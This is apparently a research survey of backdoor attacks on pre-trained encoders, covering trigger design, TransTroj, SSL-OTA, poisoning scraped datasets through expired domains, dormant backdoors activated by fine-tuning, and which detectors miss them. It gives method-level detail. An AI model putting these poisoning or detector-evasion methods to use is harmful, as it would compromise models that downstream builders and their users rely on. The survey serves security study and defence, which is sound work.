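$$L = L_{\mathrm{PT}} + L_{\mathrm{BD}}$$

$L_{\mathrm{PT}}$ is the ordinary pre-training loss, which keeps the embeddings of clean inputs useful. $L_{\mathrm{BD}}$ penalises any gap between $v_e$ and the embedding of an input that carries $e$, so after training $f'(x \oplus e) \approx v_e$ for every input $x$.

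Zhang and colleagues planted six triggers in each of two language models and two image models. They then fully fine-tuned the image models to tell cats from dogs, organic from recyclable waste, and one traffic sign from another, and the language models to recognise positive reviews, toxic posts and spam. On the image tasks, the attack success rate was 100% for every label.

This result is less impressive than it sounds. Every task had only two classes, and Zhang and colleagues identified each trigger's label only after fine-tuning, by classifying an input that contained nothing but the trigger. They fine-tuned each model with five random seeds, found that a trigger's label changed from seed to seed, and reported the best rate that any seed gave for each label. A rate of 100% for "dog" therefore means that some trigger reliably produced "dog" in at least one run, but an attacker gets only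 the victim's run.

### Two classes and ten classes

An invented example shows why the label varies. Suppose embeddings have two dimensions, with cats at $(1, 0)$ and dogs at $(-1, 0)$. The classifier gives an embedding $z$ the score $w \cdot z + b$ and labels it "cat" if the score is positive. The attacker has tied one trigger to $v = (1, 1)$ and another to $-v$. The table gives the scores from three classifiers that downstream training might produce.

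| Classifier | Real cat | Real dog | Trigger at $v$ | Trigger at $-v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w = (2, -1)$, $b = 0$ | 2 | −2 | 1 (cat) | −1 (dog) |
| $w = (2, -3)$, $b = 0$ | 2 | −2 | −1 (dog) | 1 (cat) |
| $w = (2, -1)$, $b = 1.5$ | 3.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 (cat) | 0.5 (cat) |

All three classifiers label every real picture correctly. They disagree about $v$ because no real pictures lie there, so the downstream data barely constrains its label. With the first two classifiers, the attacker can get either label, but only after testing the finished classifier to learn which trigger produces which label. With the third, both triggers produce "cat", so he can't get "dog".

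With ten classes, the attacker is much less likely to succeed by luck. If a trigger is equally likely to land on any label, it has a 10% chance of landing on "dog". With six independent triggers, the chance that at least one lands on "dog" is $1 - 0.9^6 \approx 47\%$.

Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, measured this with language models. They say that nobody can know which label a trigger will produce before fine-tuning, so they try to cover as many labels as possible. In one design, nine vectors change gradually from all −1s to all 1s. In the other, eight vectors sit at the corners of a cube, so each has an exact opposite. The table shows the average share of labels that at least one trigger produced. I calculated the last column, which gives the share to expect if eight triggers landed on labels at random.

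| Downstream task | Classes | Gradual vectors | Cube corners | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 4 | 75% | 95% | 90% |
| Subjects | 4 | 77.5% | 90% | 90% |
| YouTube | 9 | 45.6% | 67.8% | 61% |

The cube corners do only slightly better than random placement, and the gradual vectors do worse, probably because neighbouring vectors tend to fall in the same region. Adding more triggers improves coverage more than arranging them does. With 16 triggers at cube corners, coverage of the nine YouTube classes rose to 82%, against 85% for random placement. With that many triggers, an attacker who can query the finished classifier would have a good chance of finding one for the label he wants.

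The network's design can also remove this choice. Zhang and colleagues added batch normalisation, a common step that rescales a network's internal values, to one of their image models. All six triggers then produced the same label in two of the three tasks.

### Settling for any wrong answer

In *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026) conclude that an attacker who doesn't know the downstream task can't sensibly target a particular label, so they designed their attack to make downstream models fail instead. They altered HuBERT, a self-supervised speech encoder, to map recordings with a siren in the background to internal representations close in direction to a vector of all ones. This vector carries no information about the recording, so a downstream model that relies on it has no basis for its prediction.

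The trigger cut accuracy at identifying speakers from 76.9% to 0.7%, and at recognising a speaker's intent from 98.2% to 6.6%. In speech recognition, the word error rate rose from 11.4% to 98.4%. The siren raised the clean model's error rate only to 14.4%, so the sound alone doesn't explain the increase. Replacing the all-ones vector with random ones still gave error rates above 92%, so the choice of vector hardly matters to an attacker who only wants the model to fail. *BadPre* also uses a single trigger against many different language tasks.

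### Placing the trigger near a real class

TransTroj, introduced in *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), is for an attacker who wants triggered inputs classified as a particular class. The attacker downloads up to ten reference images of that class from the web and uses their average embedding as the target to which triggered inputs are mapped. In a plot of CIFAR-10 embeddings, dog pictures from the web lay in the same area as the dataset's own dogs, while none of NeuBA's preset vectors did.

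Wang and colleagues define two goals. Let $f$ be the clean encoder, $f'$ the altered one, $x \oplus e$ an image with the trigger and $x_t$ a clean image of the target class. The two images are "pre-indistinguishable" if

$$\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x \oplus e), f(x_t)\big) > \epsilon_1$$

and "post-indistinguishable" if

$$\mathrm{sim}\big(f'(x \oplus e), f'(x_t)\big) > \epsilon_2$$

The difference is whether a clean encoder already embeds the trigger similarly to the target class. Wang and colleagues give no threshold values, so these are aims for the attack rather than tests it must pass.

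The first stage leaves the encoder alone and optimises the trigger, a faint change to every pixel of the image. If $\bar r$ is the average embedding of the reference images under the clean encoder and $D_s$ is the shadow data, the attacker minimises

$$L_{\mathrm{pre}} = -\frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x \in D_s} \mathrm{sim}\big(f(x \oplus e), \bar r\big)$$

while keeping the change to each pixel below a fixed limit. The second stage fixes the trigger and alters the encoder by minimising $L_{\mathrm{post}} + \lambda L_{\mathrm{func}}$, where

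$$L_{\mathrm{post}} = -\frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x \in D_s} \mathrm{sim}\big(f'(x \oplus e), \bar r\big), \qquad L_{\mathrm{func}} = -\frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x \in D_s} \mathrm{sim}\big(f'(x), f(x)\big)$$

(The paper omits the minus signs from these two, which must be a mistake, because minimising them as printed would push the embeddings apart.) In a made-up example, the first stage might raise the similarity between the embedding of a triggered car picture and the average sunflower embedding from 0.1 to 0.5, and the second might raise it to 0.95.

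The second stage closely resembles BadEncoder. One difference is that $\bar r$ is a fixed vector, so training can't reduce the loss by moving the target, and the attacker needs no separate term to hold it in place. But the classifier will receive embeddings of real sunflowers from the altered encoder, so the attack still depends on $L_{\mathrm{func}}$ to keep those embeddings near $\bar r$.

### Why a resembling trigger might last

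Full fine-tuning tends to overwrite whatever the new data doesn't use. A white-square trigger never appears in the downstream data, so nothing there maintains its link to the target class. Wang and colleagues argue that a trigger with sunflower features is less likely to be overwritten, because real sunflower pictures in the downstream data activate some of the same features and keep them tied to the label.

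The claim that fine-tuning leaves pre-indistinguishability unaltered goes too far. Pre-indistinguishability is by definition a similarity measured in the clean encoder before fine-tuning, so it is a fixed number. The attacker needs similarity in the fine-tuned encoder, which can change.

The better evidence comes from an experiment that changed only the trigger. The model was ResNet-18, a standard image network, and the target class was "sunflower". The table gives attack success rates after full fine-tuning.

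| Trigger | CIFAR-100 | Caltech 101 | Caltech 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 68.84% | 10.94% | 6.29% |
| Wave pattern | 1.43% | 90.61% | 74.69% |
| Random noise | 1.54% | 19.64% | 0.84% |
| Optimised | 100% | 98.68% | 98.79% |

Only the optimised trigger worked on all three tasks, but the wave pattern did well on two of them. Nobody designed the wave pattern to have an embedding similar to a sunflower's, so that similarity isn't the only thing that can make a backdoor last.

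### Three supervised models and CLIP

The main comparison covers three models and six downstream tasks: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, German traffic signs, Caltech 101, Caltech 256 and pet breeds. Each downstream builder fully fine-tuned the model for 20 passes through the data. The table shows the lowest and highest attack success rates across the six tasks.

| Model | BadEncoder | NeuBA | TransTroj |
|---|---|---|---|
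| ResNet-18 | 1.0–81.3% | 2.9–13.7% | 98.7–100% |
| VGG-11 | 3.8–75.1% | 48.7–63.9% | 91.5–100% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.1–0.4% | 56.3–82.0% | 99.4–100% |

TransTroj's success rate also held steadier during fine-tuning. On Caltech 101, it fell from 99.71% after the first pass to 98.68% after the twentieth, while NeuBA's fell from 97.33% after the second pass to 46.32% after the twelfth on Caltech 256. Accuracy on clean images mostly stayed within a percentage point of the original, but two of the models lost about 3.5 points on pet breeds.

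Wang and colleagues attribute the weak results of the other two attacks to forgetting, but forgetting can't fully explain BadEncoder's results. On CIFAR-10, its success rate was 9.81% with ResNet-18 and 9.64% with VGG-11, about chance. With ViT-B/16 it was 0.09%, so the trigger must have moved even real members of the target class into other classes, as it did with BadEncoder's misclassified truck. The backdoor seems to have survived fine-tuning but produced the wrong label.

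Wang and colleagues had to extend NeuBA from two classes to many. An arbitrary vector would rarely land on one chosen class out of 256, so NeuBA's 56% success rate on Caltech 256 suggests that they identified each trigger's label after fine-tuning, as Zhang and colleagues did. If so, NeuBA had the easier goal and still did worse. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) independently supports NeuBA's poor result with ResNet-18, reporting that its success rate on a larger ResNet fell from 97.81% to 7.46% after full fine-tuning.

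The three models in the table all learned from ImageNet's labels, so none of them is self-supervised. Wang and colleagues tested the fourth model, CLIP, which is self-supervised, on three tasks, but they didn't run the other attacks on it for comparison. TransTroj's success rate was 100% on all three tasks, both with zero-shot classification and with a classifier trained on the frozen encoder. After full fine-tuning, it was between 98.85% and 100%. These results are strong, but they come from only one self-supervised encoder.

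Wang and colleagues also don't report the trigger's baseline success rate on a clean model. The first stage designs the trigger to fool the clean encoder, so it might work on unaltered models, as Chen and colleagues found with BLTO's trigger. If the success rate on clean models were high, the attacker could skip the second stage and wouldn't have to get anyone to download an altered encoder.

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* that this is a real possibility. They left the encoders unaltered and trained a network to change each picture faintly so that its embedding matched that of a chosen "threat image". Averaged over ten encoders, downstream classifiers gave the changed pictures the same label as the threat image between 61% and 100% of the time, depending on the datasets. But this attack tailors the change to each picture, which is easier than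 finding one pattern that works on all of them. The result therefore doesn't show how well TransTroj's trigger would work on a clean model, but it is a reason to test it.

### The limits of "task-agnostic"

Wang and colleagues say that their attacker has no prior knowledge of the downstream task and call the attack "truly task-agnostic", but they require the trigger to work only if the task includes the target class. To test this, they chose three classes, sunflower, leopard and kangaroo, that occur in CIFAR-100, Caltech 101 and Caltech 256. One trigger per class worked on all three datasets, with success rates of at least 97%. The attacker can therefore reuse a trigger across tasks, but has to guess correctly which class those tasks will include.

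The attacker also has to guess how specific the downstream classes will be. In another test, Wang and colleagues planted five triggers in one encoder, each for a different dataset. The target was "dog" for Caltech 256 but "Samoyed" for the pet dataset, which has no general class for dogs. All five triggers succeeded at least 98% of the time because Wang and colleagues knew the class lists.

The attacker also has to guess which reference images the downstream classifier will assign to the target class. When Wang and colleagues used a single dog picture instead of ten, one of the pictures they tried gave an attack success rate of only 6.43%, because the downstream classifier didn't recognise it as a dog. Averaging ten pictures reduces this risk as long as they broadly resemble the builder's own images.

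BadEncoder's attacker needs nearly the same things, but Jia and colleagues say openly that the attacker chooses the downstream tasks in advance. Wang and colleagues' comparison table still lists BadEncoder as needing no prior knowledge.

| | NeuBA | BadEncoder | TransTroj |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target class chosen before release | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reference images per class | None | One or more | Up to ten |
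| Knowledge of the task, according to its own paper | None | Chosen tasks and classes | None |
| "Task-agnostic", according to Wang and colleagues | Partially | Yes | Yes |

The table thus lists only one of the three attacks as partially task-agnostic, and it is the one that assumes least about the task. It has that label because its triggers may miss the class the attacker wants. This does limit the attacker's control, but it doesn't mean the attacker needs to know more about the task. The same table lists CorruptEncoder as requiring prior knowledge, although it too needs only a few reference images and a downstream task that includes the target class. TransTroj improves on BadEncoder by surviving full fine-tuning, but both attacks assume roughly the same attacker knowledge.

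Jin and colleagues use a better term for their own attacker, "task-conditioned", because he must anticipate the kind of task and the meaning of the target class. He also needs a small labelled dataset, so he knows more than TransTroj's attacker, but the term suits both.

Even an attacker who will accept any wrong answer has to guess which part of the encoder people will use. Some speech models combine the outputs of all the encoder's layers. When Yun and colleagues planted their backdoor in the last layer, the siren reduced speaker identification accuracy only from 76.1% to 74.3%. When they planted it in the fourth layer, it spread to all the later layers and accuracy fell to 0.7%.

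A targeted backdoor may still cause errors when the downstream task doesn't include its target class. In *The Ripple Effect*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in the language model BERT that caused film reviews containing the word "Trump" to be classified as negative. They then froze the model and trained a classifier on it to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 categories. The classifier put 99.88% of entries containing the trigger word in "Animal", compared with about 6% of ordinary entries. The researchers treat this as a problem for the attacker, since a user who noticed it would suspect the model, and they propose a way to suppress it. But an attacker who only wants to cause errors can use a backdoor built for one task to cause them in another task he never considered.

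## Poisoning the downstream data, alone or together with the encoder

An attacker who works through the encoder has to guess which classes other people will use. An attacker who can add examples to a builder's labelled data doesn't have to guess, because he can use the standard attack on supervised learning and label the added examples with the class he wants.

Most research on backdoors in self-supervised learning doesn't consider an attacker who can poison the downstream data, and Jia and colleagues designed BadEncoder for an attacker who can't tamper with it. But builders of downstream classifiers who collect some of their labelled data from the web are as exposed as those who train an encoder on scraped photographs. The attacker can then choose the labels as well as the images.

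### How much downstream data comes from strangers

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who build AI systems in industry. 71.6% of respondents said that outsiders had no access to their training data, and 6.6% said that it was publicly accessible. A backdoor attacker also has to give the finished system an input containing the trigger. Only 4.7% of respondents gave outsiders both kinds of access.

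These figures describe the finished dataset, though, and an attacker may be able to reach its sources. Among respondents who kept their training data closed, 47.1% used nothing from public sources, but at least 42% used some, and 10% got more than three quarters of their data that way. The survey had no question about whether the public data came with labels, so we can't tell from it how many builders would accept a stranger's labels. It also gives some support to researchers who concentrate on the encoder, since 48.1% of respondents said they fine-tune third-party models.

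An attacker may not have to write the labels. Three of the datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied contain celebrity faces and are published as lists of links, each with a name attached. Someone who buys an expired domain can pick the links that carry the target's name and serve pictures of other people with the trigger added, which has the same effect as relabelling those pictures. For $1,000, the attacker could control at least 0.61% of the images in FaceScrub, 0.32% in PubFig or 0.17% in VGG Face, although only the links with the right name would be useful. FaceScrub and PubFig publish checksums that would expose the swap, but nearly all the download tools ignore them.

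Jin, Huang and colleagues (2024) take the opposite view in *Backdoor Attack on Unpaired Medical Image-Text Foundation Models*. They regard the release stage as the weak point and consider a deliberate attack at the deployment stage unlikely, because the people who deploy a model benefit when it works well. This is a good reason not to worry about malicious builders, but it doesn't cover an honest builder who unknowingly collects poisoned data. The paper also points out that medical datasets often contain wrong labels, and if so many accidental errors get through, some deliberate ones probably would too.

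### People labelled as dogs

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *SSL-OTA*, attack object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and classify it. Their attack makes a detector classify people as dogs when the trigger is on them. They suggest this could cause trouble in, for example, a system that controls access to a building. *BadDet* (2022) had already described how a trigger can change the class of the object it is on, but for detectors in general. *SSL-OTA* applies this kind of attack to detectors built on self-supervised encoders.

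In the first version, the Naive Attack, the encoder is clean. The attacker takes some pictures of people, pastes a small coloured square in the centre of each person, and changes the label on that person's box to "dog". The builder then fine-tunes a detector on data that includes these pictures.

The second version, the Dual-Source Blending Attack, is an end-to-end attack, because the builder also uses an encoder that the attacker has altered. To make this encoder, the attacker first builds an ordinary detector on a clean encoder, using his own labelled shadow data. He then puts the trigger on the people in that data, relabels them as dogs and trains the detector further. Finally he takes the encoder out of the detector and releases it. BadEncoder needs special loss terms to bring embeddings together, but here the detector's normal loss and the false labels are enough. (Wang and colleagues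 abbreviate this version to DSBA, which is also the name of an unrelated attack. In *DSBA* (2026), a dishonest provider plants the whole backdoor in the encoder and doesn't touch the downstream data.)

### Contributing to a dataset without access to it

Wang and colleagues state that in both versions the attacker "cannot access the downstream dataset", yet the attack only works if his pictures are in that dataset. Their description of the last step shows they mean that he can't see the rest of the dataset or change it afterwards. He can still contribute to it by publishing a small poisoned dataset, which a builder who gathers data from the web may include. Someone who posts photographs of Rottweilers for a scraper to collect has the same kind of access.

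The attacker can't set the poisoning rate, because it depends on how much other data the builder uses. If he publishes 50 pictures and a builder uses all of them, they make up 0.5% of a dataset of 10,000 pictures but only 0.05% of a dataset of 100,000. The attack also works only if the builder keeps the attacker's labels. A box around a person labeled "dog" is an obvious mistake to anyone who looks at it, and a builder who pays people to relabel the pictures would remove the attack without noticing it.

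The end-to-end version also requires the same builder to take both the encoder and the pictures. Few people are likely to pick up both if the attacker publishes them separately, so he would do better to offer them together, for instance as an encoder for traffic signs with a small labelled dataset to try it on.

### What the altered encoder adds

Wang and colleagues started from an encoder trained on ImageNet with MoCo. The builder fine-tuned all the encoder's layers on either VOC2007, which has 20 object classes, or about 58,000 images from COCO, which has 80. The attacker used another 60,000 COCO images as shadow data, and the downstream poisoning rate was 0.5%.

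The attack success rate counts people whose class changes to "dog" because of the trigger, so it is close to a flip rate. It was almost zero for clean detectors. The table gives the rates for both versions of the attack.

| Detector and downstream data | Poisoned data only | Poisoned data and altered encoder | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast R-CNN, VOC2007 | 72.56% | 86.55% | 14.0 points |
| Fast R-CNN, COCO | 69.95% | 70.33% | 0.4 points |
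| Mask R-CNN, COCO | 70.51% | 71.63% | 1.1 points |

In every row, the poisoned data alone accounts for most of the success. The gain on VOC2007 is probably real, because it was 12.5 points when the target class was "sheep" and 10.7 when the attacker put the triggers at random positions. The altered encoder also let the attacker use less poisoned data. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the end-to-end attack succeeded 74.8% of the time on VOC2007, slightly more than the Naive Attack at 0.5%. VOC2007 has about 5,000 images for training and validation, so 0.1% is five images at most.

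The encoder made little difference on COCO. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because their two-part attack works better on simple datasets, and COCO's many small objects and greater variety cancel out the advantage.

The number of poisoned images may matter more. A rate of 0.5% means about 290 images on COCO but at most 25 on VOC2007. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that a fixed number of poisoned examples was still enough to backdoor a language model when it made up a smaller share of the data. If the same is true of detectors, the poisoned COCO images may have been enough to bring the attack close to its maximum success rate without the encoder's help. All four success rates on COCO are between 69.95% and 71.63%, which suggests an upper limit. This limit could arise because a detector must find a person before it can mislabel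 them as a dog, and the success rate counts only boxes with a confidence above 0.5.

Average precision, which takes boxes at all confidence levels into account, supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues measured it for the class "dog" on pictures with the trigger, counting triggered people as dogs. The altered encoder raised it by about as much on COCO (10.4 and 6.9 points) as on VOC2007 (9.5 points).

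But it isn't clear that the backdoor in the encoder produced these gains. To plant it, the attacker trained the encoder on 60,000 labelled COCO images, and the encoder in the Naive Attack had no such training. Some of the extra success could come from a better detector. On clean VOC2007 pictures, the detector with the altered encoder scored about 2 points higher than the one with the clean encoder. This advantage would be smaller when the builder trains on COCO anyway. To separate the effect of the backdoor from that of the extra training, Wang and colleagues would have had to give another encoder the same training with correct labels.

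SSL-OTA also doesn't test the altered encoder with clean downstream data. The encoder may carry a backdoor that works on its own, in which case the attacker could skip the poisoned pictures, or it may do nothing until the builder trains on them. SSL-OTA shows that poisoned labelled data is enough for a strong attack and that adding an altered encoder can make the attack stronger, but not that an attacker ever needs both.

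A detector can draw two boxes with different labels around the same object, so a high attack success rate doesn't mean that it missed the object's true class. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) repeated BadDet's attack on COCO with three detectors. Each detector labelled more than 99% of triggered objects as the target class, but it also labelled between 45% and 76% of them correctly. A door whose detector reports both a person and a dog in the same place may still respond as it would to a person. Wang and colleagues don't report how often their detectors gave an object both labels.

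They also pasted every trigger onto the image digitally. When Dunnett and colleagues tested BadDet on photographs of traffic signs with physical triggers, the success rate was 2 to 15 points lower than with pasted triggers, depending on the detector.

### Masked image models attacked at every stage

SSL-OTA never attacks the encoder alone, so it can't show which stage is the most vulnerable. Shen and colleagues attacked each of the three stages separately, using two masked image models, the masked autoencoder (MAE) and the context autoencoder (CAE), which predicts a code for each hidden patch instead of its pixels. The downstream builder always used a linear probe, so the encoder stayed frozen.

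The downstream attacker knows the task and adds labelled images that contain a trigger, but knows nothing about the encoder. The release-stage attacker uses BadEncoder's method and sees neither the pre-training data nor the downstream data. The pre-training attacker can only add triggers to unlabelled images of the target class, as in SSL-Backdoor. The table gives the lowest and highest attack success rates across both models and three downstream datasets, and the corresponding rates for clean models.

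| Attack | Attack success rate | Clean model |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream | 97.4–99.6% | 0.7–11.7% |
| Release | 66.3–99.2% | 0.7–11.7% |
| Pre-training, one trigger per image | 8.6–53.0% | 4.3–50.2% |
| Pre-training, nine triggers per image | 14.1–98.9% | 1.8–57.0% |

Shen and colleagues conclude that the downstream stage is the most fragile, but these ranges aren't directly comparable across stages. For the downstream and release attacks, they used public encoders trained on all of ImageNet. A pre-training attack requires training a new encoder, which takes a lot of compute, so they trained theirs on a subset with only 20 classes. The resulting clean MAE model was 69% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 88% for the public one.

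The attackers also had very different resources. In the downstream results above, half of the labelled data was poisoned. Grosse and colleagues cite a review of 32 backdoor papers, none of which altered more than 30%. The pre-training attacker poisoned 4.5% of the dataset, which is 90% of the target category when there are 20 classes. The release-stage attacker took his shadow data from ImageNet, so he had some of the encoder's pre-training data, although he is supposed to know nothing about it under the threat model.

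A smaller experiment is better evidence that the downstream stage is vulnerable. The downstream attack succeeded 89.37% of the time on CIFAR-10 with 50 of the 50,000 images poisoned and a trigger that covered 0.05% of the picture. On STL-10, 50 poisoned images made up 1% of the training data, but the attack succeeded only 56.23% of the time.

### When a frozen encoder blocks the attack

Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) found in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* that a frozen encoder can protect a classifier from poisoned labels. They removed the labels from a poisoned version of CIFAR-10, trained an encoder on the images with SimCLR and froze it, then put the labels back and trained only the final layers. The success rates of four attacks fell from between 98% and 100% to between 5% and 12%. Three of these attacks had poisoned 5% of the data, or 2,500 images, 50 times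 as many as in Shen and colleagues' small experiment.

A little algebra shows how this can happen. Suppose adding the trigger $e$ to an image $x$ shifts its embedding by $\delta$:

$$f(x \oplus e) = f(x) + \delta$$

A linear classifier gives class $t$ the score $w_t \cdot z + b_t$ for an embedding $z$, so a trigger that shifts the embedding by $\delta$ changes that score by $w_t \cdot \delta$. When the encoder is frozen, training the classifier can change $w_t$ but not $\delta$. If $w_t$ has length 10, a $\delta$ of length 0.01 can change the score by at most 0.1, while a $\delta$ of length 1 can change it by up to 10. Poisoned labels can therefore do little to create a backdoor if the trigger barely changes the embedding.

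Huang and colleagues found that their SimCLR encoder largely ignored the triggers, placing the poisoned images among clean images of the same true class. A masked autoencoder has to reconstruct pixels, which may be why its embeddings kept enough information about a tiny square for Shen and colleagues' attack to work. But the two experiments also used different networks and pre-training data, so this explanation is only a guess.

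The algebra also suggests how altering the encoder could help an end-to-end attacker. He would only have to make $\delta$ large, and his labelled examples would then determine which class the trigger produces. In the invented example of cats and dogs, the classifiers assigned different classes to a trigger at $(1, 1)$, and a few training pictures at that point with the label "dog" would lead them to classify it as a dog. The attacker could then release an encoder without knowing the task, and choose the target class later.

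This is the best argument for taking end-to-end attacks seriously, but SSL-OTA doesn't test it, because its encoder already links the trigger to "dog". An attacker may also be able to exploit downstream training without supplying any data. In Jin and colleagues' Poison-then-Hide attack, the altered encoder contains a dormant backdoor that the builder activates by fine-tuning on clean data. The attack succeeded up to 97% of the time.

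### One trigger or nine

In pre-training, a single trigger barely affected the masked models. With MAE, the success rate on CIFAR-10 was 53.04%, compared with 50.21% for a clean model. Shen and colleagues attribute this to masking. MAE hides 75% of each picture during training, so it often hides the trigger as well. When they put nine copies of the trigger on each poisoned picture, the success rate rose to 98.89% on CIFAR-10 and 97.74% on STL-10. Three copies were enough to reach 95.97% on CIFAR-10. Moving a single trigger onto the object made no difference.

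Masking probably weakens the attack, but it rarely hides the whole trigger. The trigger was 50 pixels wide and MAE divides the picture into patches 16 pixels wide, so the trigger usually touched 16 patches. The chance that all of them were hidden is about 1%. In most cases the encoder would have received roughly a quarter of the trigger. Extra copies leave more of the trigger visible, and they may also train the encoder to detect it, because recognising one copy helps the decoder fill in the others.

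The results with CAE also suggest that masking isn't the whole explanation. CAE hides only half of each picture, so a trigger should survive more easily. Yet even with nine copies of the trigger, the success rate on STL-10 was 15.66%, little more than the clean model's 12.53%.

The attack also depended heavily on the pattern. With nine white squares instead of coloured ones, the success rate with MAE on STL-10 was only 7.19%, and one of the three coloured patterns never worked on CIFAR-10. The pattern that did best there worked partly without poisoning, since a clean model already put 57% of the pictures with nine copies of it in the target class. An attacker who posts pictures on the web can't try several patterns on the victim's encoder. Nine squares of this size also cover about 45% of a picture, so a curator could easily notice them.

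Masking interfered with the release-stage attack too. BadEncoder compares embeddings from the clean and altered encoders, and the comparison fails if each encoder sees a different random selection of patches. With masking on, the success rate on STL-10 was 0%, and the classifier's accuracy on clean pictures fell to 47%. The success rate rose to 99.18% when the attacker turned masking off while altering the encoder, which someone who only supplies data can't do.

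### Which detectors caught which attacks

Shen and colleagues tried three established detectors. For each class in the finished classifier, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that would make the classifier assign every picture to that class, and it flags the classifier if one class needs an unusually small pattern. STRIP blends each incoming picture with others and flags that picture if the prediction hardly changes. The spectral signatures method searches the training data for images with unusual embeddings.

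| Detector | Downstream attack | Release attack | Pre-training attack (nine triggers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Detected | Missed | Missed |
| STRIP | Missed 0.75% of triggered inputs on CIFAR-10, 7.5% on STL-10 | Missed more than 99% on both | Missed 11% on CIFAR-10, 94% on STL-10 |
| Spectral signatures | Detected when half the data was poisoned, missed at 1% | Nothing to examine | Detected |

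None of the three detectors caught the release-stage attack. Spectral signatures could not have caught it, because the attack involves no poisoned training data. Shen and colleagues think STRIP failed because the altered encoder places triggered pictures close to the reference image, so they behave like ordinary pictures of the target class when blended. Some newer detectors examine the encoder itself, but none of these three does.

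The results for the downstream attack are less reassuring when the attacker poisons little data. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack still succeeded 94.67% of the time, and spectral signatures gave the poisoned images lower suspicion scores than the clean ones. Shen and colleagues don't report whether the other two detectors still worked at this rate. SSL-OTA poisoned an even smaller share of the downstream data, and Wang and colleagues tested it only against pruning, which removes neurons that clean images seldom activate. Pruning weakened the attack but also made the object detector worse at detecting objects in clean images.

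An end-to-end attacker also leaves more evidence for the builder to find. The poisoned pictures in SSL-OTA show people in boxes labeled "dog", while altering only the encoder leaves no false labels in the builder's data. If the encoder's backdoor would have worked without the poisoned pictures, adding them only increases the risk of getting caught.

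## Whether an upstream backdoor survives downstream training

An attacker who has altered an encoder needs poisoned downstream data only if the backdoor can't survive downstream training without it. If clean fine-tuning erases the backdoor, upstream-only attackers threaten only builders who freeze their encoders, and attacking other builders requires access to their labelled data. Results so far are mixed. Full fine-tuning roughly halved DRUPE's success rate, but TransTroj's stayed above 90%.

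### Why frozen layers pass a backdoor on

Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, studied developers who download a trained "teacher" network, replace its last layer and train the result on their own data. Developers often freeze most of the copied layers, and tutorials from Google and Facebook suggested training only the new last layer.

The Latent Backdoor attack targets a class that the teacher model doesn't have yet. For example, an attacker might release a network that recognises celebrities, hoping that a company will adapt it to recognise its staff, including his target. He alters the network so that a face with the trigger produces nearly the same values at an inner layer as the target's face. The released network has no output for the target, so nobody can find the backdoor by checking its outputs. The company unknowingly completes the backdoor when it adds the target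 as a class.

This works for the same reason as an attack on a frozen encoder. If a frozen layer produces similar representations for the two faces, the later layers can't distinguish between them, however much clean data the builder uses for training.

The argument fails if training also changes the layers up to that point. The attacker therefore has to place the backdoor in a layer that the builder won't change, and Yao and colleagues suggest that he recommend which layers to freeze in the instructions he publishes with the model. Of the four defences they tested, only training more of the layers disrupted the attack, though this may reduce accuracy. Jin and colleagues report that the attack's success rate fell from 99% to 0% when the builder trained all the layers.

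### What full fine-tuning changes

There is no obvious reason why training on clean data should remove a backdoor. Clean pictures don't contain the trigger, so the builder's loss doesn't penalise the backdoor.

An invented case shows that a backdoor could in principle survive any amount of clean training. Suppose one unit in the encoder outputs exactly 0 on every clean picture and 1 when the trigger is present, and that its output pushes the embedding towards the stop signs. Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to its effect on the loss. On clean pictures the unit stays off, so small changes to its weights have no effect and training leaves them as they are. (Many training runs also shrink all weights slightly at every step, which would wear the unit down eventually.)

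The attack can still fail, because the rest of the network changes. The unit's inputs from earlier layers may change so that it no longer detects the trigger. Or fine-tuning may move the stop signs to another part of the embedding space, so that the unit pushes triggered pictures towards a different class. BadEncoder's results in the TransTroj comparison look like the second kind of failure, since after full fine-tuning the trigger still moved pictures, but to a class other than the attacker's target. Real backdoors are also much less separate than this one, because they share most of their weights with the encoder's ordinary features, and training changes those weights directly.

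An attacker who expects full fine-tuning wants the target class to stay in roughly the same place in the encoder's feature space. He can prepare the encoder for the downstream task in advance so that fine-tuning changes it less.

### Attacks that plan for fine-tuning

Two attacks published after Latent Backdoor try to use fine-tuning to the attacker's advantage. In the Hibernated Backdoor, the attacker sets the weights so that the updates from clean training also strengthen the backdoor. In FAB (Finetuning-Activated Backdoor), the attacker simulates fine-tuning while preparing the weights and looks for weights that produce the backdoor afterwards. Jin and colleagues argue that both attacks rely on the downstream task closely resembling the pre-training task.

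Their own attack, Poison-then-Hide, has the same aim but allows for a larger difference between the tasks. The attacker has no access to the builder's data or training, but he has a small labelled dataset that resembles the builder's, such as public chest X-rays if he expects somebody to build a pneumonia detector. He uses it to simulate fine-tuning several times and to find a faint trigger that works on the resulting models. He then trains the encoder on the expected task and the backdoor together, and suppresses the backdoor before release.

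On ResNet-50, a larger version of ResNet-18, the trigger succeeded 0.01% of the time before fine-tuning and 87.05% afterwards. The task was to sort aerial photographs from the RESISC dataset into 45 kinds of scene, with "parking lot" as the target. In the same test, FAB's success rate fell from 97.25% to 22.40%, Latent Backdoor's stayed at 1–2%, and Hibernated's reached only 12.30%.

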